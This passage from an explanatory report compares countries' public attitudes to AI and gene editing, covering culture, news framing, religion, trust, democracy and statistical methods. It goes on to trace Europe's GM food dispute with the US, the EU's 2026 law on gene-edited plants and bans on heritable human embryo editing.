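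Japanese participants found it easier to believe that robots have souls, rating the idea 2.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 0.7 among Americans. But among the Japanese participants who read about the emotional robot, seeing a mind in robots had a correlation of only 0.25 with feeling comfortable, accounting for about 6% of the variation in comfort.

Tradition may therefore help explain why humanlike robots bother Japanese people less, but it is a poor explanation for why people are comfortable with machines in general. South Koreans are also more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robotic surgery, though Shinto has almost no followers there and Christians outnumber Buddhists. Messages from government and popular culture could matter in Japan too. Yam and colleagues note that the government has long promoted robots as an answer to the country's ageing population, while popular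 stories such as *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon* have friendly robot heroes.

### How messages could move a national average

News organisations can influence opinion by choosing which stories to cover and by framing them, which means stressing some aspects over others. A report on an AI system that reads scans, for example, could focus on earlier diagnosis or on radiologists losing work. Biały and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment with a representative sample of Americans. Those who read about AI as technological progress became more supportive of policies favouring it, while those who read about its risks became less supportive. Such experiments show that framing can change people's answers immediately afterwards, but outside an experiment people meet competing frames and may forget most of them.

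The American political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that public opinion depends heavily on whether political leaders agree. People who follow the news hear more of what leaders say, but tend to reject messages from the other side. So the best-informed people in every party become a policy's strongest supporters when all leaders support it, but move furthest apart when leaders disagree.

Party conflict over AI can divide a country without changing its average approval, while a government with no organised opposition can raise the average considerably. Suppose 45% of people in a country support one party, 45% support another and 10% support neither, and each party's leaders can move their own supporters' approval of AI by ten percentage points. If both parties promote AI, national approval rises by nine points (0.9 × 10). If one promotes it and the other attacks it, the two changes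 cancel out.

In the United States, *In AI We Trust* (2025) found that the links between people's choice of media, their trust in those managing AI and their support for AI differ between liberals and conservatives. But conflict between the parties doesn't explain why Americans are so worried, because in 2026 even Republicans, the less concerned side, were well above Pew Research Center's international median for concern.

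### What people read about AI in different countries

China's government promotes AI openly. On 17 August 2026, the front page of the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* carried two matching columns about AI (China Media Project, 2026). One promised that AI would develop in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable" way for people in China, and the other promised that China would share its advances with poorer countries. This message presents safety as something the leadership guarantees. Biały and colleagues cite an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found much national pride and optimism about AI and almost no mention of risk.

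Before ChatGPT, European coverage could be nearly as favourable. Biały and colleagues found that 86% of 2,240 articles in three German newspapers between 2016 and 2021 presented AI positively. Coverage in several countries has since been more critical. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that leading newspapers in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil were more critical from 2020 to 2023 than researchers had assumed. *Disappointment or hype?* likewise found a mostly cautious tone in three prominent American dailies.

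In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared English-language news about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. They used two language models to identify the moral of each of the 8,924 articles and classify its tone as positive, neutral or negative. The moral of North American articles was more often caution, with keywords such as "risk", "greed" and "exploitation", and less often progress or cooperation.

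About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. Piper and Pearman also examined 4,000 articles on other subjects and found that 41% of the North American ones were negative, compared with 15% to 25% elsewhere. North American journalists therefore write more negatively in general, and are if anything slightly less negative about AI than about other subjects. When the researchers compared AI articles with the same tone, North America's lead in cautionary morals shrank from 15 percentage points to five. This adjustment may remove too much of the difference, because worry about AI could itself make an article negative, but the comparison with other subjects doesn't have this problem.

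The reason for the negative tone may not matter for public opinion, since a reader in Toronto still sees more bad news about AI than one in Delhi. The study is weaker evidence of what readers in China see, because English-language outlets there write largely for foreigners.

News media in different countries also differ in which AI risks they cover. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 31,252 freely available articles from the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Articles from India and Israel were much less likely than those from the other four countries to cover socioeconomic and environmental risks, the category that includes job losses. Indians and Israelis are also among the least concerned about AI. This suggests that news coverage may influence concern, but most Indians don't read news in English, and editors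 may leave out risks that their readers don't worry about.

### Whether coverage changes opinion

Studies find fairly weak links between people's news habits and their views of AI. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed Pew's 2019–20 survey of 20 publics and found that opinions of AI were weakly related to how often people saw science news and how well they thought the media covered science. In a survey of 981 Americans, Li, Zheng and Xu (2025) found that trust predicted opinions of AI better than media use did.

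In China, heavier exposure to official messages sometimes goes with more favourable views. *Dataset for Study on Media Exposure and AI-Related Attitudes* (Zhou and Rui, 2025) describes a survey of 299 people in which those who saw more media coverage of AI in healthcare were more positive about it, partly because they thought it less risky. The link was weaker among people who had used such services more, perhaps because they relied more on experience than on the news. Another online survey, of 738 people, found that users of television and the messaging app WeChat saw more benefits in AI, but newspaper readers saw fewer. The state controls newspapers too, so its promotion of AI can't be the whole explanation.

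Government promotion hasn't removed worry in China either. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Cognition and Empowerment*, found widespread anxiety about technology among Chinese city dwellers. Both researchers work at state institutions, and they urged the government to pay attention to public opinion on AI.

Carma, a media monitoring company, compared 12,000 articles about AI published in 2025 with the views of 6,300 people in 19 markets. It classed 57% of the coverage as positive and found that in most of the markets the media overstated how excited people were, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. This suggests that people don't simply adopt the tone of what they read.

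### Telling culture and messages apart

Like the values Inglehart described, ideas about the self change too slowly to explain the jump in worry about AI between 2022 and 2023. News coverage can change in months, and a comparison of 1,682 headlines in ten American and European newspapers found that negative sentiment rose by more than half after ChatGPT's release. But ChatGPT could have alarmed journalists and the public separately, without the coverage influencing public opinion. Americans were also lukewarm about AI before the coverage became more negative. *Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of only 35 articles, found that the American articles were more optimistic than pessimistic in 2020. Yet fewer than half of Americans in Pew's survey of that period thought AI had been good for society.

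Migrants are informative because they bring their culture with them but come under a different government and usually see different news. The psychologists who compared Americans, Chinese and Japanese had earlier studied 675 students at a Canadian university. Students of East Asian descent were more open to chatbots than those of European descent. Among the East Asian students, those born in Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot less than those born elsewhere, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Growing up in Canada may have weakened the influence of their families' ideas about machines, but students born abroad may also still follow news from Asia. Researchers could separate these explanations by recording when people arrived and which media they use. If messages matter most, people's views should change within a few years of switching to Canadian news. If culture matters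 most, differences should persist among migrants' children who have followed only Canadian news.

A third comparison is between places that share much of their culture but have different governments. Taiwan has a free press and competitive elections, and about three-quarters of Singapore's citizens are ethnically Chinese. Both were among the four publics most favourable to AI in Pew's 2019–20 survey, so people with a largely Chinese cultural background can favour AI without Beijing's control of the media. But culture may not explain their support, because both governments promote AI and Taiwan earns much of its income from making computer chips. A better test would be to ask the same question of random samples in Taiwan and in Fujian, the Chinese province across the strait that many Taiwanese families originally came from.

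The opposite comparison is between groups that differ in culture but live under the same national government and have access to the same national news. In Ge and colleagues' study, African Americans valued connection with AI more than European Americans did. This supports culture as an explanation of what people want from AI, though not necessarily of whether they think AI is good for society.

Government messages can become part of a culture if they last long enough. Germany was divided for four decades, and after reunification in 1990, people from the formerly communist east were more likely than western Germans to want the state to provide for them. In 2007 the economists Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that this difference would take 20 to 40 years to disappear. If China's government promotes AI for decades, Chinese people may stay enthusiastic about it after the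 promotion stops.

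## Testing the explanations together

China's enthusiasm for AI fits several explanations, including rising incomes, official promotion and culture, and one country can't show which matters most. Comparing many countries helps only partly, because income, religiosity and trust tend to vary together. Richer countries are usually less religious, and Edelman finds less trust in institutions in developed countries than in developing ones.

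### Why separate correlations can't settle the matter

Suppose that across 24 countries, favourable views of AI have a correlation of −0.6 with income and 0.5 with religiosity, and that income and religiosity have a correlation of −0.7 with each other. Either of the first two figures would look convincing alone. A partial correlation measures how closely two things move together after allowing for a third. For religiosity and views of AI, allowing for income, it is:

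partial correlation = (0.5 − (−0.6 × −0.7)) / √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.08 / 0.57 = 0.14

The partial correlation for income, allowing for religiosity, is −0.40. With 24 countries, chance would produce a partial correlation stronger than about 0.41 one time in twenty, so neither result would still be convincing. Yet income and religiosity together would account for 37% of the variation in national views, which would rarely happen by chance. Researchers would know that at least one of them was linked to views of AI, but not which.

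Testing more explanations together makes it harder to separate their effects. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten observations for each predictor, so a survey of 25 to 40 countries can test only two to four national traits at once. Interviewing more people in the same countries doesn't help, because the number of countries stays the same. Countries with unusual combinations of traits are more useful, such as Saudi Arabia, which is rich and religious, or Vietnam, which is neither, but there are few of them.

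Suitable studies are also scarce. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, only 10.4% compared countries, while 28.3% were about the United States.

### A model with two levels

Statisticians use two-level models to separate differences among compatriots from differences among countries. A simple one for religion and income is:

view of AI = starting point + b × (own religiosity − national average) + g × national average religiosity + d × national income + u + e

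Suppose the view of AI runs from 0 to 100 and religiosity from 0 to 10.

- The coefficient b compares people in the same country. It is the difference in their views when one is a point more religious than the other.
- The coefficient g compares equally rich countries. It is the difference in their average views when one public is a point more religious than the other.
- The coefficient d compares equally religious countries that differ in income.
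- The term u is whatever else raises or lowers answers throughout one country, including a poor translation.
- The term e is whatever else makes one person differ from their compatriots.

If b is −2 and g is 3, more religious people are less favourable than their compatriots, but more religious countries are more favourable. The invented example in the section on religion shows the same kind of reversal. A country with an average religiosity of 8 would be 12 points more favourable than an equally rich one with an average of 4. Two people who both score 6, one from each country, would differ by 20 points, because the one from the more religious country is less religious than her compatriots and the other is more religious than his. For yes-or-no answers, researchers put log odds on the left side of the equation instead.

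A survey of 1,000 people in each of 25 countries has 25,000 observations for estimating the individual coefficient b, but only 25 for the national coefficients g and d. Using simulated data, Bryan and Jenkins showed in *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects* (2015) that researchers can estimate individual coefficients reliably when they have many respondents but few countries. The margins of error on the national coefficients, however, tend to be too narrow, so chance results look like real effects. Textbooks' recommended minimums range from 10 to 50 countries.

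### Income and democracy in 47 countries

*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) is the largest recent attempt to test national traits together. It uses the University of Melbourne's survey of 47 countries and adds political regime as a further explanation. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to governments that don't explain their decisions may be more willing to accept unexplained decisions from a machine.

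People in emerging economies were more accepting of AI than people in advanced ones, by 1.5 standard deviations of the national averages. When the researchers allowed for the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, the gap fell to about 1.0. It fell to 0.2, too small to distinguish from chance, when they also allowed for income per person, age, sex, education and AI literacy. Less democratic countries were still somewhat more accepting. This result held with democracy scores from 2017, so AI's effects on politics since then can't explain it, and a similar pattern remained without China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt.

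Among the 42 countries with scores on an index of cultural individualism, people in more individualist countries were less accepting of AI, but this link disappeared in the fullest model. That counts against individualism as a separate reason for national differences in acceptance, though the index covers only one part of culture.

The fullest model of the gap between emerging and advanced economies has 12 predictors for 47 countries, or fewer than four countries per predictor. Kiss and Rosa-García warn that this sample limits how many predictors they can include. AI literacy is also a doubtful predictor because it includes how well people think they can use AI and whether they have had training, and people who like AI are more likely to practise and to sign up for courses. Controlling for literacy may therefore remove part of the enthusiasm that the model is supposed to explain. Democracy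 overlaps with other explanations, such as government control of the news and respondents' fear of giving the wrong answer.

### What predicts individual views in 24 countries

Flanders and Nungsari took nearly the opposite approach in their October 2026 study of provisional World Values Survey data. They gave a computer program the answers to 287 survey items, rather than a few chosen traits, and had it find whatever best predicted people's views of AI. Of the 40,960 respondents in 24 countries, 33,803 called AI good or bad for humanity, and the program was used to predict which answer each of them gave. It builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers trained it on most of these respondents and tested it on a fifth they had held out.

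They measured the model's accuracy with a score called the AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person who called AI good a higher chance of being favourable than a randomly chosen person who called it bad. For example, the model might give three favourable people chances of 80%, 60% and 40%, and two unfavourable people 50% and 30%. Pairing each favourable person with each unfavourable one makes six pairs. The favourable person has the higher chance in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about .83. Random guessing would score .5 and perfect prediction 1.

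The model scored .769. Science optimism, which the survey measures with a single question, was by far the strongest predictor. When the researchers fitted a separate model to each country several times, this question was among the ten most useful at least once in each of the 24 countries. No other question reached the top ten in nearly as many countries.

Even so, removing the question lowered the score only to .747, a loss of about 8% of the model's advantage over random guessing. Removing every question about science lowered it to .746. Other answers, such as those about education, partly make up for the missing ones. Science optimism is therefore the strongest of many fairly weak predictors.

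The researchers also trained the model on 23 countries and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each country. The average score was .654, compared with .731 for models trained on each country's own respondents. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the score was below .55, barely better than chance, so the factors that distinguish supporters from sceptics elsewhere barely predict opinion in these four countries.

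These last scores measure how well a model ranks people within one country, not whether it can predict a national average. A model could rank people perfectly within Sweden and within Nigeria and still not explain why one public is more favourable than the other.

### Three groups of countries

To compare countries, Flanders and Nungsari sorted them by people's values and social position, without using people's views of AI. The last column of the table shows how much more favourably people viewed AI if they were one standard deviation more optimistic about science, after allowing for their other values.

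| Group | Countries | AI is good for humanity | Link with science optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% | No clear link |
| Mixed | Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% | 8 points |
| Secular-emancipative | Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% | 14 points |

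The mixed group is the least favourable to AI. This doesn't fit a ladder of modernisation, in which views would become steadily more or less favourable as countries became richer, more secular and more liberal about personal choices. People in the mixed group also lean more towards strict authority and have less confidence in institutions than the average for all 24 countries, so the group's values aren't simply halfway between those of the other two.

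The percentages leave out people who had not heard of AI. Including them moves the secular group ahead of the religious-traditional one, but the mixed group is still last, at about 50%, so the percentages still do not rise steadily from religious-traditional to mixed to secular. However, the religious-traditional group has only four countries, so its average could easily change if the survey covered a few more like them.

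Science optimism doesn't explain the order of the groups, because it was lowest in the religious-traditional countries, where people who gave an opinion viewed AI most favourably.

Grouping people by their values explained their views no better. Across 11 groups of people with similar values, the share calling AI good ranged from 49% to 62%, but the differences between the groups accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in people's answers. A secular group was the most favourable, three religious groups were within two percentage points of it, and another religious group was the least favourable.

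The study has serious limits for explaining national differences. The survey data are provisional, and the 24 countries include neither China nor India, two of the publics whose enthusiasm most needs explaining. The design was exploratory, and the researchers developed their methods while working with the data, which makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a finding. They repeated the analysis with different groupings and with only the 16 countries surveyed from 2024. The link with science optimism still varied in strength each time, but most of the finer contrasts did not hold up.

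### Whether science optimism explains views of AI or restates them

Someone who thinks technology makes the world better will probably think the same of AI, since AI is a technology. The two questions are numbers 118 and 121 in the questionnaire, so people answered them within minutes of each other. Both are about the world as a whole, so a cheerful person might answer both positively. AI is also so prominent now that people may think of it when an interviewer mentions technology, and their view of AI would then affect their science optimism.

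Flanders and Nungsari argue that judgements of AI and gene editing are related but distinct, because AI raises particular worries about surveillance, jobs and machines making decisions. Their results partly support this. If the two questions measured the same thing, answers to them should be strongly linked everywhere, but the link was weak or absent in the religious-traditional countries. But unfamiliarity with AI could also weaken the link there, by making answers to the AI question more haphazard.

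Even if science optimism influences views of AI, most of what needs explaining is why some people and countries are more optimistic about science than others. Nisbet and Nisbet try to explain this optimism with two-level models that include each country's human, democratic and scientific development. If development affects views of AI, it could therefore do so partly through science optimism.

The possible effect of optimism about science on national averages is also modest. If one country's people were on average half a standard deviation more optimistic about science than another's, the links in the table imply they would be about four to seven points more favourable to AI. The largest gaps between countries are several times that size.

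A better test would be to follow the same people over time and see whether those who become more optimistic about science later become more accepting of AI. An older survey at least avoids the problem that AI now dominates discussion of technology.

### Individual differences in 20 publics

Rice and Wu analysed 32,330 people's answers to Pew's 2019–20 survey. Views of science were the strongest individual predictor, even when tested together with religiosity, trust, education, age, sex and exposure to science news. In 19 of the 20 publics, people who thought science had been good for society were more likely to say the same of AI, allowing for the other factors.

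Trust came second and was clearly linked to views of AI in 17 publics. The measure combined trust in the government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders. Trust in business leaders mattered most, and trust in the military hardly mattered. The three exceptions were India, South Korea and Taiwan, which were among the four publics most favourable to AI. People there who distrusted institutions evidently liked AI almost as much as those who trusted them, so trust is a poor explanation for why these publics are so favourable.

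More religious people were less favourable to AI in 11 publics, including Malaysia, Brazil, South Korea and several Western ones, but the link was weak. Averaged across the 20 national results, a one standard deviation increase in favourability to science would raise a person's chance of calling AI good from 60% to about 68%. The same increase in trust would have about the same effect, while the same increase in religiosity would lower the chance from 60% to about 57%.

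Rice and Wu's model gives each public its own baseline but includes no national traits such as income. It can therefore show whether India and France differ because they contain different kinds of people, but not which national traits set them apart. Where people lived accounted for 6.7% of the variation in their views before the researchers allowed for individual differences, and about 5% afterwards. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second leaves out people who skipped any question. Still, they suggest that most of the gap between countries would remain if their people were equally religious, trusting, educated and favourable to science.

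The individual factors also predicted views best in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, and worst in India and Malaysia. Many of these explanations come from research in Western countries, where they seem to work best.

*Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in 20 Countries* (Wang, 2025) tested both individual and national factors. Flanders and Nungsari cite it as evidence that both matter. Because the study covers only 20 countries, its results on national traits are subject to the problem that Bryan and Jenkins describe.

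### AI and gene editing in the same people

Studies that measure the same people's attitudes to both technologies can show whether one explanation works for both. *Who Is Skeptical About Scientific Innovation?* (Veckalov et al., 2023) did this with two Dutch samples totalling 614 people, testing several beliefs at once as possible explanations for attitudes to AI, human gene editing and nanotechnology.

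More religious people were consistently more sceptical of gene editing, but not of AI or nanotechnology. This fits the idea that the main religious objections concern embryos and altering the human body. People who considered themselves spiritual and people who disliked tampering with nature were more sceptical of all three technologies. Lower faith in science partly explained these links. In *Why such distrust in science*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, co-author Bastiaan Rutjens says that religiosity is usually not a primary factor in scepticism about AI, and that spirituality, moral concerns and trust in science matter more.

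The samples were small and the Netherlands is a secular country, so the results may not apply where nearly everyone is religious. They also don't directly explain why countries differ. But they suggest that a survey asking only about religiosity could miss beliefs about nature that affect acceptance of both technologies, including among people who never go to church.

Broad religious categories can also hide differences between the groups within them. A 2026 survey of 4,939 American adults, *Which religious and personal characteristics predict attitudes toward gene editing?*, found general support for gene editing across nine religious and non-religious groups. Atheists were the most supportive and mainline Protestants the least, even though mainline churches tend to be more liberal. Pew's 2018 survey had found mainline Protestants far more accepting of embryo testing than white evangelicals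 were, so the order of the groups may depend on what researchers ask.

In Switzerland, Ormond and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.46 between support for gene editing and caution about it, which means many people could want treatments and still worry about them.

### How well each explanation holds up

The table rates the evidence for each explanation, separately for differences within countries and between them. For AI, trust in institutions is the only explanation with reasonable support at both levels, though liking AI may also lead people to trust its regulators. Science optimism and religion look much stronger as explanations of differences within countries than between them. There is less evidence on gene editing for every explanation, because so many of the studies cover a single country.

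| Explanation | AI: within countries | AI: between countries | Gene editing: within countries | Gene editing: between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic development | Better-educated people are often more favourable | Richer countries worry more in recent surveys; no link with income in 2019–20 | Little evidence | Linked only to views on raising intelligence |
| Religion | Weak link with less favourable views | No clear link | Strong in many Western countries, especially on embryos | No clear link |
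| Trust in institutions | Moderate in most countries, but not in India, South Korea or Taiwan | Moderate: more trusting publics worry less | Little direct evidence | Mixed |
| National culture | Some evidence from beliefs about minds in machines | Some evidence on what people want from AI; little on overall approval | Dislike of tampering with nature matters in the Netherlands | Little evidence |
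| News and government messages | Weak | Plausible, but cause and effect are unclear | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Democracy | Does not apply | Less democratic countries are more accepting, but this overlaps with other explanations | Does not apply | Little evidence |
| Science optimism | Strongest predictor, but no clear link in four religious-traditional countries | Weak: those four countries have low optimism and favourable views | Low faith in science plays a part in the Netherlands | Weak: Japan is positive about science but wary of gene editing |

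## What gene technology shows about international rules

National differences in opinion affect international rules only if governments act on them. Several European governments acted on public opinion about GM food, which led to a trade dispute with the United States, Canada and Argentina. By contrast, most countries with a policy on heritable gene editing forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, although majorities in all 20 places Pew surveyed in 2019–20 approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease.

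### How Europe turned against GM food

At first the EU followed American policy. Tiberghien and Papic note that European governments supported a 1994 World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that bases food safety rules on scientific evaluation, and that the EU began authorising GM crops in 1996. That year British supermarkets started selling a purée made from GM tomatoes. It was cheap and clearly labelled, and it sold well.

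Two other events in 1996 worked against GM food. In March the British government, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, admitted that the cattle disease BSE had probably infected humans. In the autumn the first American GM soya reached Europe. Exporters had mixed it with ordinary soya, so shoppers couldn't tell which foods contained it. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against it. According to *GM Foods* (Birks, 2000), sensational British headlines peaked over ten days in February 1999. Major retailers refused to stock GM products.

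Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, measured the change with a 1999 survey of 16,082 people. He counted people as opponents if they called GM food useless, risky and morally unacceptable and didn't want to encourage it. Their share rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999, but these percentages leave out everyone whose answers didn't fit one of three common patterns. Among all respondents, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. Many Europeans seem to have stopped supporting GM food without becoming firm opponents.

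Supermarkets added to the suspicion. A small British chain, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, removed GM ingredients from its products, and other chains followed, mainly to stay competitive. People in Gaskell's focus groups took the removals as proof that they had been eating something unsafe for years.

### Why Americans reacted differently

*Worlds apart* (Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues, 1999) compared European and American surveys from 1996 and 1997, before the worst headlines about GM food. According to The Irish Times' *Americans are 'more positive' about GM foods than Europeans*, Americans were already much more supportive of GM food and its regulators, although they knew less about the science. But they were less happy than Europeans with genetic testing and animal-to-human transplants, so they weren't keener on gene technology in general.

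Gaskell and his colleagues thought BSE had made Europeans suspicious of industrial farming and of the officials who oversee it. Unlike Americans, Europeans also tended to value farmland as part of their natural environment. European newspaper coverage of gene technology was generally positive between 1984 and 1996, even as the public grew warier, so hostile coverage is a poor explanation. But European papers published more stories than the Washington Post, and the amount of coverage may have made people suspicious whatever its tone.

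The US and the EU also had different rules. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) explains that US policymakers from the 1980s onwards rejected laws aimed at the process of genetic manipulation. They regulated each product under the rules for its type, so GM soya was treated like any other soya. The EU partly did the same, but it also required special approval for each GM crop because of how scientists had made it. Opponents could fight each application, while American shoppers saw no GM labels and had no votes on GM crops to follow.

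European governments also had a smaller biotechnology industry to protect. Just Food reports estimates, cited by the researchers Lynch and Vogel, that about 1,300 American biotechnology companies employed 153,000 people in 1996–97, compared with 485 companies and 39,000 people in the EU. These causes overlap too much for anyone to say how much each contributed. Medicines made with the same techniques met far less resistance on both continents. As *Opposition to transgenic technologies* puts it, "there are no 'Frankenpills' on posters". People with diabetes benefit from GM insulin, while the first GM crops mostly benefited farmers and seed companies.

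### Five governments stop approvals

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new GM approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Gaskell's national figures suggest that this position matched public opinion in those countries. Among people whose answers fitted a common pattern, opponents averaged 66% in the five countries and 46% in the other ten member states. Austria, where 70% were opponents, didn't join the declaration, but it had already banned a GM maize on its own territory. The survey took place after the declaration, so the governments' stand may also have influenced opinion.

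Five governments could block approval by member states because it required 62 of 87 weighted votes and the five held 30, which left the others with 57. Once the member states failed to decide, the European Commission could legally have approved the crops, but it chose not to. A minority of governments therefore stopped approvals for the whole EU, including the Netherlands, where only 25% were opponents.

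The EU ended the halt by making its rules stricter. Under two regulations from 2003, companies must trace GM ingredients through the supply chain and label food if more than 0.9% of any ingredient is GM. Approvals resumed in 2004. Few European shops sell food with such a label. However, meat and milk from animals that ate GM feed don't need one, so the EU still imports large amounts of GM soya.

### The trade complaint and the ruling

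The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in May 2003. About a third of America's $46 billion in food exports came from GM seed, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'*. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, reports that the US also blamed the European halt for restrictions in some developing countries. In 2002, for example, Zambia refused American GM maize during a severe food shortage, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe.

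USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a summary from the US trade negotiator's office, describes a WTO panel ruling from September 2006. The panel found that the EU had applied a general halt to biotech approvals from June 1999 to August 2003, which the EU had denied. WTO members may require approval before a product goes on sale, but they must not delay the procedure unduly. The panel found undue delay in the general halt and in 24 of 27 product cases. It also ruled against several EU countries' bans on products that the EU had already approved, because no adequate risk assessment supported the bans.

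The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could require approval for it. *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, from the campaign group Oakland Institute, notes that the complainants had not challenged the EU's GM law itself. The EU had resumed approvals by the time of the ruling.

The ruling changed little on European farms. In 2009 most member states voted against making Austria and Hungary lift their bans on growing a GM maize. In 2015 the EU let governments ban the cultivation of GM crops for reasons such as land use or farm policy, and 17 of the 28 members did so across their territory. Canada and Argentina settled with the EU in 2009 and 2010. The US asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008, but a month later it and the EU agreed to suspend the arbitration. The Office of the US Trade Representative still lists the case as pending.

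A separate treaty, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, suits the European position better. Governments adopted it in 2000, and it came into force in 2003. Exporters need the importing country's consent before they first ship a living GM organism that will enter the environment, such as seed. The procedure is simpler for grain meant for food or feed. A government may refuse an import when the science is uncertain. The WTO agreement also allows precautions when evidence is incomplete, but only provisionally, and the government must seek better evidence and review its decision.

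More than 170 parties have joined the Protocol, but the three complainants have not, so the WTO panel declined to take it into account. The conflict over GM food produced two overlapping sets of international rules, and some of the largest exporters are bound by only one of them.

### The EU's 2026 law on edited plants

In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM rules also cover plants made with newer gene-editing methods. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and the European Parliament gave final approval on 17 June 2026. The law came into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, so edited plants remain under the GM rules until then.

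The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants whose edits add no genes from species they couldn't be crossed with. It has two categories:

- Category 1 plants have changes that could also arise naturally or through conventional breeding. Once officials have verified this, the GM rules no longer apply, so the plants need no GM risk assessment and the food no label.
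- Category 2 plants have more complex changes and stay under the GM rules. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide always belong here, even if the change is small.

The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) adds that bags of Category 1 seed must carry a label, that organic farmers may use neither category, and that governments may still ban the growing of Category 2 plants.

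One reason for the change is that customs officers can't always enforce a ban on importing edited plants. If an edited plant and a conventionally bred one have identical DNA, no laboratory can tell them apart.

The law passed narrowly. Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against it in April 2026, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained (Council of the EU, 2026). The law needed the support of governments representing 65% of the EU's population, and the 18 in favour represented 66.59%, according to Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs*. Greece, with about 2.3% of the population, could have stopped the law by abstaining, but it voted in favour, as did the other four governments that had blocked approvals in 1999.

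European opinion of GM food had softened by then. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* reports that reluctance fell from 86% in 1999 to 66% in 2010, although the surveys may not be strictly comparable. By 2019, Europeans were more likely to name antibiotics and pesticides than GM ingredients when asked about their food worries. Still, the countries that voted against the law included Austria and Romania, whose publics were among the least hopeful about genetic engineering in the EU's 2024 survey.

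According to Changeur in *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*, Austria argues that dropping risk assessments for Category 1 plants conflicts with the Cartagena Protocol. The protocol once supported Europe's position against American exporters, and Austria is now citing it against the EU's own law. The law also brings the EU closer to Argentina, which has exempted many edited crops from its GM rules since 2015, but it does not change the old disagreement over GM crops.

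### A widely shared ban on heritable editing

He Jiankui made his announcement in November 2018, on the eve of an international summit on human genome editing in Hong Kong. At the first such summit, in Washington in 2015, the organisers had called it irresponsible to make edited babies until the technique was safe and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. They didn't explain how to measure that consensus. The Hong Kong organisers condemned He's experiment but also called for a responsible path towards trials. In 2020 a commission of American and British science academies proposed starting with serious single-gene diseases, in couples with little or no chance of having an unaffected child of their own. At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers still considered heritable editing unacceptable for the time being.

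These scientific bodies can't make law. The only binding treaty on the subject is the Oviedo Convention of 1997, drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It forbids any intervention that aims to change the genome of a person's descendants. About 30 European countries have ratified it, but Germany and the United Kingdom haven't signed it. Critics in Germany thought it protected embryos and patients too little, while the British government thought it restricted research too much. Both countries still forbid pregnancies with edited embryos under their own laws, so the ban extends beyond the countries that ratified the treaty.

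After He's announcement, the WHO called on regulators and ethics authorities not to approve research on heritable editing until its implications had been properly considered, Courthouse News reports. In 2021 its expert committee published a governance framework. The committee recommended a global register of human gene-editing research and a way to report illegal or unsafe work, and advised countries on building their own oversight. The WHO cannot punish a country that ignores this advice.

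China tightened its law after the scandal. The court had convicted He of practising medicine without a licence because no law dealt specifically with edited babies. Since March 2021, implanting an edited embryo has been a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. The US has no such criminal law. Instead, Congress has used the annual budget since 2015 to bar the FDA from considering applications for trials with edited embryos, so no trial can legally begin. Privately funded laboratory research is still legal in much of the country.

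Some companies now want to make heritable editing a treatment. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin Genomics, a New York company, aims to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that another American company, Preventive, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The same year, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. South Africa drew attention in 2024 for research guidelines that set conditions for heritable editing, although its health law may forbid the practice.

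### Whether these laws follow opinion

National laws on heritable editing don't closely match public opinion. Among the 20 publics surveyed, Spain's approval of using it to treat disease was the highest, yet Spain has been a party to the Oviedo Convention, which bans it, since 2000. Japan's approval was the lowest, but for years the country relied on guidelines without criminal penalties.

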